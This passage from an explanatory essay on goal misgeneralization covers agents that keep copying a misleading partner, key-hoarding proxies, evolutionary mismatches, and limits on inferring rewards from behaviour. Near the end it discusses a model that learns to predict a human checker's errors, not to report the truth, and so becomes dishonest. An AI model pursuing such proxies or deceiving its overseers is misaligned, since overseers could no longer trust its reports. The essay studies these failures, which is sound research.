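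$$q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$$

points per sphere. In training, $q$ was close to 1. Copying breaks even when half of the partner's visits are correct, and with a partner that always chooses a wrong sphere the agent loses a point at nearly every visit. The better it is at keeping up, the faster it loses points.

When Bhoopchand and colleagues had the bot switch from the right order to a wrong one after the first 900 steps of an episode, the agent kept following the bot. In another episode, the bot showed a wrong order from the start and disappeared halfway through, and the agent kept repeating the wrong route by itself.

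Unlike the keys agent, this agent has a memory, and it also observes its own rewards, so it could have detected the repeated penalties and stopped following the bot. But the bots in its training were nearly perfect, so it had never had a reason to stop following one.

The agent did cope with clumsy partners. When the researchers added random movements to the bot, which they had never done in training, the agent could still learn and remember the route with up to 30% noise, and could follow the bot successfully even at 50%. This kind of noise leaves the link between the partner's route and the reward intact, because a bot that moves erratically toward the right sphere still shows the right order. A test of how well the agent tolerates poor demonstrations would therefore not have revealed the failure.

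The way the researchers trained the agent also contributed to its dependence on the bot. In a small, empty world with four spheres, the agent first learned to follow the bot, then to remember its route, and finally to find the order without the bot by trying spheres and watching its reward. When the researchers instead made the world larger as the agent improved, it never reached that last stage. This suited the researchers, who wanted an agent that learns from others, but it also kept the proxy useful throughout training.

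Partners can support a good habit as well as a bad one. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) trained a selfish agent alongside others that imitated how considerate it was. When it acted greedily, the others soon did the same to it, so it learned to hold back. When training continued without the imitators, it returned to free-riding. Restraint had increased its reward only because its partners reciprocated, and since the agent was still learning, it dropped the habit once that benefit disappeared. The agent that followed the bot, by contrast, had fixed weights by the time its partner became misleading. It could have adapted only by using a strategy it had already learned, and it had not learned one from training with reliable partners.

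## Why training favors proxies that dynamics can break

When keys are scarce or partners are reliable, the proxy works in training, and it is often easier to learn than the intended reward, partly because an untrained agent achieves it more often. In the earlier rough model of a maze with five keys and ten chests, an agent with no key has a 0.40 probability of finding a key within ten steps, but only a 0.15 probability of finding a key and then a chest in that time.

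Picking up a key earns no reward in this maze, so the agent can learn from it only indirectly, through the critic. Many algorithms, including PPO, judge an action partly by how much the critic's estimate $\hat V$ of future reward changes:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

Suppose the critic has learned that an agent with a key usually opens a chest soon, so its value estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.9 when the agent picks up a key. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta_t$ is $0 + 0.99 \times 0.9 - 0.5$, or about 0.39. Although the reward at that step was zero, the algorithm then makes the agent more likely to pick up keys, which is correct as long as keys are scarce.

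The number of keys can also predict the reward perfectly. If every training maze has ten chests and between one and five keys, the agent can always open as many chests as there are keys. In a maze with ten keys and three chests, a critic that counted only keys would predict ten openings instead of three.

Finally, "go to keys" is a simple rule, because the agent only has to recognize a key. A better rule is to fetch a key only when there are more chests left than keys in hand, but this requires counting both and comparing the totals. When keys are scarcer than chests, that condition always holds, so an agent that checks it behaves the same and earns the same reward as one that doesn't. Training therefore gives the agent no reason to learn the check.

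### The best reward for a limited learner

Designers can also put a proxy into the reward on purpose, and this often works better than rewarding only what they care about. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, call the quantity that ultimately counts "fitness", by analogy with evolution. They define the optimal reward function for an agent $A$ as

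$$r^{*}_A = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\, c\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_A$ is the set of reward functions the agent could use, and $P$ is the distribution of contexts it might live in. The history $h$ is everything that happens while the agent learns from reward $r$ in context $c$, and $F(h)$ is the fitness of that whole lifetime. The set includes a reward equal to fitness, so the optimal reward does at least as well as that. It can do better if the agent has a short life, a poor memory or some other limit. But the optimal reward depends on the agent and on $P$, so a reward that is best for one distribution of contexts may be bad for another.

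In Singh and colleagues' first experiment, an agent lives on a 6-by-6 grid with boxes in two of the corners. When the agent opens a closed box, it has one step to eat the food inside before the food escapes. Open boxes close again with probability 0.1 per step. Fitness is the number of times the agent eats. Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 reward functions that depended only on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes.

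In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function gave 0.3 or 0.5 for having just eaten, −0.01 for being hungry just after opening a box, and −0.05 for being hungry at any other time. A hungry agent therefore got 0.04 more reward for opening an empty box than for not opening one. The agent opened boxes for the first half of its life with no gain in fitness, but by the time food appeared, it had learned where the boxes were and how to use them. The best reward based on fitness alone treated hunger the same whether or not the agent had just opened a box, and led to lower fitness.

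During those first 10,000 steps, the agent's behavior resembles collecting surplus keys. This behavior is useful only because food later appears in the boxes. If food appeared elsewhere on the grid, the same reward would presumably keep leading the agent to empty boxes.

In the second experiment, a bird looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. The bird can't see a worm until reaching it, and after it eats one, the next appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird plans ahead using a learned model, but the model has no memory of where the bird has already looked. So after the bird finds a worm in one place, the model wrongly predicts more food there.

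Singh and colleagues added a bonus for actions that the agent had not taken recently in its current state. The bonus is proportional to $1 - 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of steps since the agent last took that action there. The best combination put a weight of 0.989 on this bonus and 0.147 on eating. Over 10,000 steps, agents with this reward ate 408.7 worms on average, compared with 60.5 for agents that acted at random and 1.1 for agents rewarded only for eating. The potential-based bonuses described earlier couldn't have helped the agents rewarded only for eating, because those bonuses leave the best policy unchanged, and for this planner the best policy under the plain reward is to get stuck.

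The bonus for variety suits an environment where each new worm appears in a different place. If worms kept reappearing in the same corridor, the bonus, which has almost seven times the weight of eating, would probably lead the bird away from its food.

An experiment in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) is closer to the keys and chests. Food is in one corner of a grid and water in another. Only eating counts toward fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. Of the 3,240 reward functions tested, every one that beat the best purely fitness-based reward penalized thirst. Fitness depended heavily on the size of the penalty and peaked when the reward for being thirsty was 0.04 lower than the reward for not being thirsty. Some reward functions made drinking so attractive that the agent was rarely thirsty but ate too little. The right penalty depends on the environment's dynamics,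 specifically how quickly thirst returns and whether it prevents eating.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested whether such proxies are useful because the agent is limited. They let the bird see the worm but restricted how many steps ahead it could plan. With eight or more steps, it could plan a path to the worm from anywhere, and no reward worked better than a plain reward for eating. With zero steps, it acted at random whatever the reward. Between zero and eight steps, the bonus for variety helped, in some cases as much as planning two steps further ahead. This suggests that designers of more capable agents have less need to add proxies to the reward, but it doesn't show that such agents will learn fewer proxies themselves.

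### Why evolution would reward eating

Natural selection favors organisms that leave descendants, but people also enjoy food for its own sake. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, explain this with a model of a single choice. An animal can take a risky opportunity to eat or pass it up. It survives to reproduce with probability $p$ if it eats and $q$ if it doesn't. It doesn't know these probabilities exactly, and $\delta$ is its own estimate of $p - q$. If survival has a utility of 1 and eating has an additional utility of $y$, the animal eats when $y + \delta > 0$. They prove that the best value of $y$ satisfies

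$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,p - q \mid \delta = -y\,\big] = 0$$

This means the animal should be undecided exactly when eating makes no difference to survival on average. If its estimates are right in those cases, the best $y$ is zero and a utility for survival alone is enough. Eating, however vital, needs a utility of its own only if the animal misjudges those cases.

In one of their examples, $p$ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the animal knows it exactly. The true value of $q$ is 1/3, but the animal's estimate of $q$ is a random number between 0 and 1. When the animal judges the two choices equally good, eating is actually better by 1/6 on average. The best bonus for eating is 1/3.

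Now suppose food becomes plentiful, so that an animal that skips this meal survives with probability 2/3, but its estimate of $q$ is still random. The best bonus is then −1/3. An animal that still has the old bonus does worse than one with no bonus at all:

| Survival if the animal skips the meal | Overall survival, no bonus | Overall survival, bonus of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 50.0% | 52.5% |
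| 2/3 | 66.7% | 59.9% |

The bonus corrected a mistake about the danger of going hungry. Once going hungry is less dangerous, the correction has the wrong sign.

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that an individual animal can't learn the value of food by trial and error, because births are too rare for it to find out which nutrients lead to healthy ones. They cite related work by Robson, in which rewarding only descendants leaves an animal with too small a sample to learn from. Experience can also mislead, because a famine may follow many generations of ample food. An animal that lost its appetite after a few good years would be learning too fast. An appetite that looks excessive in a time of plenty may therefore still be useful if shortages return.

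### Calories and a butterfly

For much of human evolution, a shortage of calories often limited how many people survived. Samuelson and Swinkels accept the usual explanation that appetites that evolved then now make it hard for many people to avoid overeating. According to *Non-exercise activity thermogenesis (NEAT)*, 600 million adults and 100 million children were obese in 2015.

It is less clear how much of this is due to plentiful food. *Trends over 5 Decades in U.S. Occupation-Related Physical Activity* (2011) notes that several papers attribute most or all of the rise in American obesity to people eating more, partly on the grounds that leisure-time exercise has stayed about the same. The paper argues that leisure exercise takes up little of the week and that changes in physical work could matter more. *The obesity epidemic* (2020) reports that in Finland, the share of men in physically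 demanding jobs fell from 60% to 38% between 1972 and 2002, and the share of women from 47% to 25%, though more people exercised in their free time. An appetite that stays the same can become excessive because food is easier to get or because daily life burns fewer calories.

Edith's checkerspot, a butterfly, provides a clearer case. At Schneider's Meadow in Nevada, it originally laid its eggs on a small native plant. Cattle ranchers then introduced plantain, a common weed. *Butterflies embrace maladaptation and raise fitness in colonizing novel host* reports that at first no females preferred plantain and only a few readily accepted it, but the offspring survived better on it from the start. The population gradually evolved a preference for plantain. *Plantago species are emerging model organisms for functional genomics and stress biology* (2025) reports that when ranching stopped, other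 plants took over the land and the butterflies died out, even though their native host was still abundant.

The butterflies' inherited preference for plantain was an accurate proxy for their offspring's survival as long as the cattle stayed. After the cattle left, the native plant was still there, as the chests are in a maze full of keys, but the butterflies no longer preferred it.

Researchers call this an eco-evolutionary trap. *Preference, performance, and chemical defense in an endangered butterfly* describes the more familiar ecological trap, in which insects lay eggs on an exotic plant where few offspring survive. It also gives examples of butterflies that have switched to a new plant successfully.

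### Is evolution like training?

*Are humans misaligned with evolution?* summarizes a common argument that an AI system may not pursue the goal it was trained for, just as humans evolved under pressure to spread their genes but don't try to spread them as much as possible. One commenter on that post argues instead that humans are a great success by evolution's measure because there are so many of them.

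This objection has some merit in the case of calories. The modern appetite is clearly bad for health, but it is much harder to show that it reduces fitness, because obesity shortens lives and a shorter life doesn't necessarily mean fewer descendants. The butterflies are better evidence because the whole population died out.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to a related comparison with human evolution, used to predict that AI systems will suddenly become much more capable, as humans did. Pope points out that animals learn a great deal during their lives, but almost all of it is lost when a generation dies, and selection only slightly shifts the mix of inherited traits. A neural network, however, keeps its weights from one update to the next. Pope is arguing about capabilities, but this difference also matters for goals.

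The formula for the optimal reward involves an outer search for a good reward function and an inner search in which the agent learns from that reward. Evolution corresponds to the outer search. It gave people a built-in liking for sweet food, which is a reward for a proxy. The keys agent had a built-in reward only for chests, so any attraction to keys came from the inner search. Singh and colleagues call built-in rewards primary and learned ones secondary.

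The evolutionary cases therefore show that a useful means can become harmful when conditions change, however well it worked before. But only evidence from trained agents can show whether an agent trained on the right reward will learn such a proxy.

### Proxies that survive a change

A proxy can also carry over to new dynamics better than a learned behavior. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) trained one neural network to produce rewards for another. In each round, a new agent started with a random policy and learned only from these internal rewards. The researchers then adjusted the reward network so that future agents would collect more external reward over their lifetimes.

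The transfer tests swapped left with right and up with down, or added four diagonal moves. New agents still learned well from the learned internal rewards. Policies trained in advance with two other methods, MAML and RL², did poorly when the directions were swapped. The internal reward depended on where the agent ended up and not on which action it took, so swapping the actions didn't make it wrong. When the actions stayed the same, RL² did better than the internal reward because its agents already knew how to move around.

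Zheng and colleagues also built a room where the agent has to fetch a key, which earns no reward, before it can open one of three boxes. Agents trained on the external reward alone never learned to open a box, but agents with the learned internal reward became nearly optimal. The internal reward reflected the need for a key, which held in every lifetime used to train the reward network.

These results don't show that a reward for keys would hold up if there were more keys than needed. The researchers ran the swapped-direction test in a different room, which had no key, and they didn't try extra keys or boxes that open without one. Swapping the buttons changes how an agent reaches an object without changing the object's value.

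Sorg and colleagues found similar transfer in another foraging task. In one grid, the agent couldn't tell where it was inside a dark room. In another, a large fan blew it away from its food. In both, the agent's model kept making errors about one area, and the agent did better to go around it. A reward that penalized the agent for entering places it predicted badly worked in both grids, despite their different dynamics. In the windy grid, the agent ate 0.078 worms per step with the reward tuned in the dark room, 0.081 with one tuned in the windy grid, and 0.034 with a reward only for eating. If the only way to the food had led past the fan, the same penalty could have kept the agent from eating.

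Internal rewards can prepare an agent for change if the change is regular. In another of Zheng and colleagues' experiments, two objects swapped their external rewards every 250 episodes. Shortly before each swap, the learned internal reward began to penalize the agent for its current choice. The agent then behaved more randomly, and it recovered quickly after the swap. But the reward network had learned from many lifetimes with the same schedule, whereas the keys agent had never trained with a surplus of keys.

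### Which goal an agent learns

If several goals fit the training reward equally well, something other than the reward has to determine which one the agent learns. Brown and Young looked for that factor in their mazes with objects of different colors and shapes. They trained 298 agents, some on one object and others on one object and then a second, with three million steps per stage. Some mazes also contained a decoy that earned no reward. The researchers then tested every agent for 100 episodes on each of 276 pairs of objects.

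An agent's choice depended on which features were easy for it to learn. Shape usually mattered more than color. The cross was the strongest feature and black was the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. Agents also often continued to favor features of their first object after they had trained on a second one.

Brown and Young explain both effects with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its color and shape. Training raises the value of the rewarded object until it reaches a target $v^{*}$. If one ignores spillover between features, each feature's value $u_i$ changes by

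$$\Delta u_i = (v^{*} - v)\,\frac{k_i}{k_{\text{color}} + k_{\text{shape}}}$$

Here $v$ is the object's value before training, and $k_i$ measures how quickly the agent learns feature $i$. The fitted values of $k$ are about 8.9 for a cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for a diamond.

Suppose the target is 1 and all values start at zero. An agent trained only on a red cross gives the cross shape a value of 0.66. If the agent first trains on a red diamond, it gives red a value of 0.56 and the diamond shape 0.44. When it then trains on a red cross, the cross already has a value of 0.56 because it is red. Only 0.44 is left to gain, and the cross shape gets 0.29 of it. The agent still values the diamond shape more than the cross shape, although its latest training rewarded only the cross. In the experiments, too, agents valued the second object's shape much less if they had already learned to value its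 color.

The full model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs with a clear preference. A version that used only the last stage of training was correct in 77.3%, so the earlier stage mattered. The order of the stages made less difference on average, since a version that ignored it still reached 87.1%. These figures come from fitting the models to all the agents, but the full model also did best when Brown and Young held out a quarter of the training sequences. They trained each agent only once and used a single network design.

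The same mechanism could explain why the keys agent never learned to compare keys with chests. Once going to keys earned nearly all the available reward, a more accurate rule could add little. The mechanism also suggests that an agent trained first with scarce keys and later with plentiful ones might keep some of its attraction to keys. Brown and Young's experiments can't confirm this, because they changed which object earned the reward, not how useful one object was for obtaining another.

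## What behavior under one set of dynamics reveals about the goal

Training can leave an agent pursuing a proxy, so it would be useful to identify its goal before the dynamics change. Suppose an observer watches an agent behave optimally in its training environment and wants to predict what it will do in another. The observer could use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function that explains the behavior, then work out the best policy for that reward under the new dynamics. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives the example of a reward learned from one car's driving in one city, which engineers might reuse to train a different car in another city.

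Many reward functions can explain the same behavior, and how many depends partly on how the agent makes mistakes. If an agent always takes the best action, an observer can tell which action is best but not by how much. If the agent sometimes errs, and makes worse errors less often, its error rates also show how much worse the other actions are. Skalse and Abate prove that under two common models of such errors, behavior determines the reward up to potential shaping, the safe kind of bonus described earlier, and S'-redistribution. Neither changes how the reward ranks policies in the environment where the observer inferred it, so this ambiguity is harmless as long as the dynamics stay the same and the observer has the right model of the errors.

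### The same average from different outcomes

S'-redistribution changes the reward for particular next states but keeps the average over next states the same. Two rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ differ in this way under the transition rule $T$ if, for every state $s$ and action $a$,

$$\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, R_1(s,a,s') = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, R_2(s,a,s')$$

Suppose an agent with a key stands in front of a chest with a stiff lock. If it tries the key, the chest opens with probability 0.8 and the key breaks with probability 0.2. It can also walk away for a certain reward of 0.5. One reward function gives 1 for an open chest and 0 for a broken key. Another gives 0 for an open chest and 4 for a broken key. Trying the key is worth 0.8 on average under both, so an agent with either reward would try it. The two agents differ only when the lock changes:

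| Chance that the chest opens | Value of trying the key if an open chest is worth 1 | Value of trying the key if a broken key is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 (tries the key) | 0.80 (tries the key) |
| 0.95 | 0.95 (tries the key) | 0.20 (walks away) |
| 0.40 | 0.40 (walks away) | 2.40 (tries the key) |

An observer can't tell which reward the agent has from its choices at the original lock, however long they watch. Any values $x$ for an open chest and $y$ for a broken key fit the behavior if $0.8x + 0.2y = 0.8$. With $x = 184.8$ and $y = -735.2$, for example, raising the chance of opening from 0.8 to 0.81 raises the value of trying the key from 0.8 to 10. Other pairs that fit the behavior can give any other value after the change, positive or negative. The same is possible for every action whose next-state probabilities change, because outcome values that have the same average under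 the old probabilities can have different averages under the new ones.

Skalse and Abate prove that if rewards that differ only by S'-redistribution can't be told apart from behavior, an observer can't be sure of inferring a reward with the right optimal policy under any other transition rule, even one that differs for a single action in a single state. Whatever the true reward, some pairs of rewards that fit the behavior rank policies in almost exactly opposite orders under the new rule.

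One example is a gridworld with a slippery floor. An agent that steps right lands straight to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for any move that ends further right and −1 for any that ends further left. Another gives −1 for landing straight to the right and 2 for landing diagonally to the right, with the signs reversed on the left. Both average 1 for stepping right, −1 for stepping left and 0 for stepping up or down. If the floor dries and every step goes where the agent aims, the first reward favors going right and the second favors going left.

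Knowing the scale of the rewards helps more with small changes than with large ones, because the worst cases need extreme rewards when the change is small, as the value of −735.2 for a broken key suggests. If the observer knows that both outcomes at the lock are worth between 0 and 1, the open chest must be worth at least 0.75. If the chance of opening rises from 0.80 to 0.81, trying the key is worth between 0.7975 and 0.81, so the agent will certainly still try it. If the chance falls to 0.40, trying the key is worth between 0.4 and 0.9, and the observer can't tell whether the agent will walk away.

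An observer learns nothing about the reward for events that never occur. Skalse and Abate's definition allows any change to the reward for a transition with zero probability. In a maze with three keys and ten chests, the agent never picks up a key it can't use, so its behavior there can't reveal how much it values such a key.

A new discount factor causes a similar problem through potential shaping. Suppose an agent can reach a goal directly or through a halfway stop. Adding 99 to the reward for reaching the stop and subtracting 100 for leaving it changes nothing when $\gamma$ is 0.99, because the later penalty is discounted to $0.99 \times 100 = 99$ and cancels the bonus. When $\gamma$ is 0.9, the penalty counts for only 90, so the detour gains 9 points. Since $\gamma$ can represent the chance that the episode continues at each step, this can happen when episodes become shorter.

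### Rewards that depend only on the state

The observer can learn more about the reward by assuming something about its form. If the reward depends only on the current state, it cannot be redistributed among possible next states. That leaves potential shaping, but most potentials would make the reward depend on the action too, which the assumption rules out.

Behavior under one set of dynamics doesn't rule out every alternative goal. Suppose an agent with discount factor $\gamma$ must step left or right every turn on a ring of ten numbered squares. Adding $\gamma$ to the reward of every even square and subtracting 1 from every odd square doesn't change its behavior, because the agent alternates between even and odd squares whatever it does. Each $\gamma$ cancels against the −1 one step later, which is discounted to $-\gamma$. But if the agent is later able to stand still, the altered reward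 gives it an extra $\gamma$ per step for waiting on an even square.

Fu and colleagues (2018) gave a condition meant to exclude such cases, as part of a method called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. They call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and they require a chain of links between every two states. On the ring, links never connect an even square with an odd one, so the condition fails. In a corridor with a wall at each end, an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is. An end square can therefore lead to itself or to its neighbor, which links an even square with an odd one, so the condition holds.

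*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) later showed a gap in this argument when transitions are random, using an example with three states. The first and last states are permanent, and from the middle one the next state is equally likely to be any of the three. All three states are linked, which was supposed to force the potential to be the same everywhere. But random transitions constrain only the average potential of the next state. If the three states have potentials of 0, 1 and 2, the average from the middle state is 1, which equals the middle state's own potential, so the constraint is met even though the potentials differ.

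They replace the condition with one on the matrix $P$ of transition probabilities under the expert's policy. With $I$ the identity matrix and $|\mathcal{S}|$ the number of states, they require

$$\operatorname{rank}(P - I) = |\mathcal{S}| - 1$$

This means that a potential must be constant if its average value after one step equals its current value in every state. In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) present the condition as both necessary and sufficient. They also show that it almost always holds in large environments with randomly drawn transition probabilities.

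The new condition can't be sufficient either. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe a world with states 0 and 1 in which the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the agent does. $P - I$ has rank 1, as required. But since actions have no effect, every policy is optimal for every state-based reward, and the observer can't even distinguish a reward from its negative. The matrix $P$ averages over the agent's actions, but an agent's choices reveal its reward only where actions have different effects.

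A condition that does work compares the actions. Suppose the observer knows the reward up to potential shaping, as with the noisy agents above. The remaining ambiguity is a harmless constant exactly when no potential $f$, other than a constant one, satisfies

$$\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, f(s') = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a')\, f(s') \quad \text{for all } s, a, a'$$

On the ring, a potential that alternates between 0 and 1 satisfies this condition, so the reward stays ambiguous. In the corridor, only constant potentials satisfy it. In the world where actions have no effect, every potential does.

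The agent is rewarded for the transition in which a chest opens, so the reward doesn't depend only on the maze state described earlier. It would depend only on the state if the state also recorded that a chest had just opened.

### One goal under two sets of dynamics

The observer can also watch the agent in a second environment. Suppose its choices show that trying the key is worth 0.8 to it when the chest opens 80% of the time and 0.5 when the chest opens 50% of the time. If $x$ is the value the agent places on the chest opening and $y$ is the value it places on the other outcome, then $0.8x + 0.2y = 0.8$ and $0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5$. The only solution is $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, so the agent wants open chests. If the lock could also jam, there would be three unknown values, and the observer would need a third environment.

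The published results mostly assume that the reward depends on the state and action but not on the next state, which again leaves only potential shaping. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that two noisy agents with the same reward determine it up to a constant if their transition rules or discount factors differ in a suitable way. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test for whether two transition rules $T_0$ and $T_1$ are different enough:

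$$\operatorname{rank}\big[\,E - \gamma T_0,\;\; E - \gamma T_1\,\big] = 2|\mathcal{S}| - 1$$

Each row of this matrix corresponds to a state-action pair, and $E$ picks out the potential of that state. Each half of the matrix therefore describes the changes to the reward that one agent's behavior can't reveal. The rank is $2|\mathcal{S}| - 1$ exactly when adding a constant is the only change to the reward that neither agent's behavior can reveal.

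*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that an experimenter who can present any environment needs only a few to distinguish between rewards that explain the same behavior. If the choice of environments is restricted, picking the most informative one at each step does nearly as well as the best choice of the same number of environments.

These conditions assume perfect knowledge of each agent's policy, but in practice an observer has a limited number of demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour illustrate why this matters by adding a second expert to their two-state world. Both experts get a reward of 1 for being in state 1. For the first, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the current state and action. For the second, this probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by $\beta$. The rank condition fails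 when $\beta$ is 0 and holds for any positive $\beta$, however small.

If $\beta$ is tiny, though, the second expert has almost no reason to prefer one action over another, and its behavior also fits a reward of −1 for state 1 almost perfectly. An observer who settles on that reward may be badly wrong in a new environment. Suppose that in state 1, one action now leads to state 0 and the other stays, while state 0 always leads back to state 1. The true reward favors staying in state 1, but an agent that strictly follows the inferred reward leaves at every opportunity, so it is in state 1 only every other step.

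Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no rank condition with principal angles, which measure how far apart two sets of directions are. Here, each set contains the changes to the reward that can't be detected from one expert's behavior. When $\beta$ is tiny, the two sets nearly share a direction besides the constants, so the angle is close to zero and a small error about either expert's behavior can cause a large error in the inferred reward. If the angle is large enough and the inferred reward explains both experts' behavior closely enough, the best policy for that reward is nearly optimal for the true one under any transition rule.

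Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward inferred from a single expert transfers if the change in dynamics is small enough. They limit the size of the rewards, exclude dependence on the next state, and assume a noisy expert that visits every state reasonably often. Skalse and Abate allow rewards of any size that can also depend on the next state, so the two results don't contradict each other.

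The second environment can differ from the one where the agent will eventually work, so an observer could learn about a risky situation from a safe one. But these results assume that the agent acts nearly optimally for the same reward in both environments. A trained network may fail in the second environment, and then its behavior there is weak evidence about its goal.

### From observer to trainer

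A trainer starts with the reward and has to produce an agent, without knowing which goal the agent will end up with. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) is about training an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, but one of its lemmas, which has three premises, applies to goals in general.

The first is goal-environment ambiguity. In every training context $c$, the intended reward $R$ and some other reward $\tilde{R}$ have the same optimal policies:

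$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi; c) = \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi; c)$$

The second is substantial divergence: in at least one other context, every policy optimal for $\tilde{R}$ does very badly on $R$. The third is indifference, which means training may produce any agent that acts optimally for $R$ in all the training contexts.

Training may produce an agent whose goal misgeneralizes. Because of the ambiguity, an agent that acts optimally for $\tilde{R}$ everywhere is also optimal for $R$ in every training context, so an indifferent training process may produce it. In the context where the two rewards diverge, this agent competently pursues $\tilde{R}$ and does very badly on $R$.

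The two rewards at the lock satisfy the first two premises. They agree on every policy while the chest opens 80% of the time, and with a better lock the agent that prefers broken keys gives up a nearly certain reward. The proof needs only a weaker form of the first premise, that policies optimal for $\tilde{R}$ are also optimal for $R$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this condition for a non-distinguishing context. The keys-and-chests maze meets it only approximately. In the worked example with three keys and ten chests, the best policy for the key-collecting proxy lost 4% of the intended return, so a training process that found the exact optimum would reject it. Actual training may well tolerate such a small loss.

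### Is training really indifferent?

The lemma's conclusion depends mostly on the third premise, which already allows training to produce any agent that performs perfectly in the training contexts. Friedl and colleagues call an algorithm indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either one. The lemma therefore shows that the developers can't be certain of the outcome, but it doesn't establish how likely a bad outcome is.

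They also give an example of a training process that isn't indifferent, because it continues until the agent reaches a certain level of capability and so selects agents above that threshold over agents below it. But this doesn't distinguish between two agents that both act perfectly in training and differ only in their goals.

Real algorithms do tend to produce some such agents rather than others, as Brown and Young's experiments with shapes and colors showed. That isn't reassuring in itself, since the goal they tend to produce may be the proxy. For the lemma to stop applying, the developers would have to know that their algorithm favors the intended goal over every diverging alternative that fits the training contexts.

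Skalse and Abate describe knowledge that could help an observer infer the true reward from behavior. If the true reward is probably simple, an observer who always chooses a simple reward that fits the behavior will probably be right, provided that no two simple rewards fit the same behavior but lead to different behavior when the dynamics change. This can fail when a proxy goal is at least as simple as the intended one. In CoinRun, the agent ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin, and "get to the end" is at least as simple as "get the coin".

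Developers might also train agents using feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings, as Friedl and colleagues suggest. This feedback could distinguish between two agents that behave identically, if the methods can reliably identify what the networks represent.

### Rewards are data too

The evidence so far has been behavior, but the trainer and the training algorithm also have access to the reward for each step. In Friedl and colleagues' formal definition, every entry in the training data includes the value of the reward.

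Someone who watches only the agent's choices at the lock can't tell whether it values open chests or broken keys. But if they also see the payments, they learn from the first broken key that breaking one pays 0, not 4. An agent that learned to predict rewards from this data and planned with its predictions would choose correctly with a new lock, once it knew the new probabilities.

The keys-and-chests maze is similar. In training, the agent received no reward for picking up keys and a reward of 1 for each chest it opened, which directly contradicts the idea that a key has a reward of its own. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on these rewards still went out of its way to collect surplus keys. Their algorithm, PPO, doesn't require the policy to track which event produced a reward. An agent with a separate reward model might avoid this failure, though it would also need to plan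 well with that model in unfamiliar mazes.

In CoinRun, the training rewards wouldn't show whether the agent was being rewarded for getting the coin or for reaching the end of the level. The coin was always next to the wall at the end, so both explanations predict the same rewards at the same moments. The training data can't separate them unless the algorithm is biased toward one for some other reason or the trainer adds levels where the coin is elsewhere.

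Friedl and colleagues give an example with the same problem, in which an agent learns to judge whether computer code is correct and a human engineer checks its answers. If the engineer is always right during training, the agent gets the same rewards for reporting the truth as for predicting what the engineer will say. The two goals diverge on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. If the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, predicting the engineer earns more reward than telling the truth. Under some technical assumptions about the environment, every agent that acts optimally for the training reward is then dishonest.

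### Known goals, unknown beliefs

An observer who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict what the agent will do, because its behavior may fit several beliefs about how the world works. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much uncertainty this leaves. They assume the agent maximizes a known utility according to some internal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment.

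Their main example is a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments. In training, 40% of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. The observer knows how often each treatment works:

| | Good outcome, at that level | Bad outcome, at that level | Good outcome, other patients | Bad outcome, other patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Treatment B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 40% |

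Treatment B is better in training, with good outcomes in 60% of patients against 40%. Suppose a second drug then brings everyone's blood pressure to the level that 40% of patients had naturally. One might expect the system to choose B again, since B worked for all the patients already at that level.

But the other 60% may respond differently once their blood pressure changes, and the data don't show what the system believes about them. For each treatment, it could believe anything from helping none of them to helping them all. So it may expect B to work in anywhere from 40% to 100% of patients and A in anywhere from 20% to 80%. B's expected advantage therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.8, and the observer can't rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues give two complete models of the disease that match every number in the table but recommend different treatments after the change.

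With two treatments that don't themselves affect blood pressure, the general bound is

$$\text{advantage of B} \;\geq\; P_B(z, \text{good}) - P_A(z, \text{good}) - \big(1 - P(z)\big)$$

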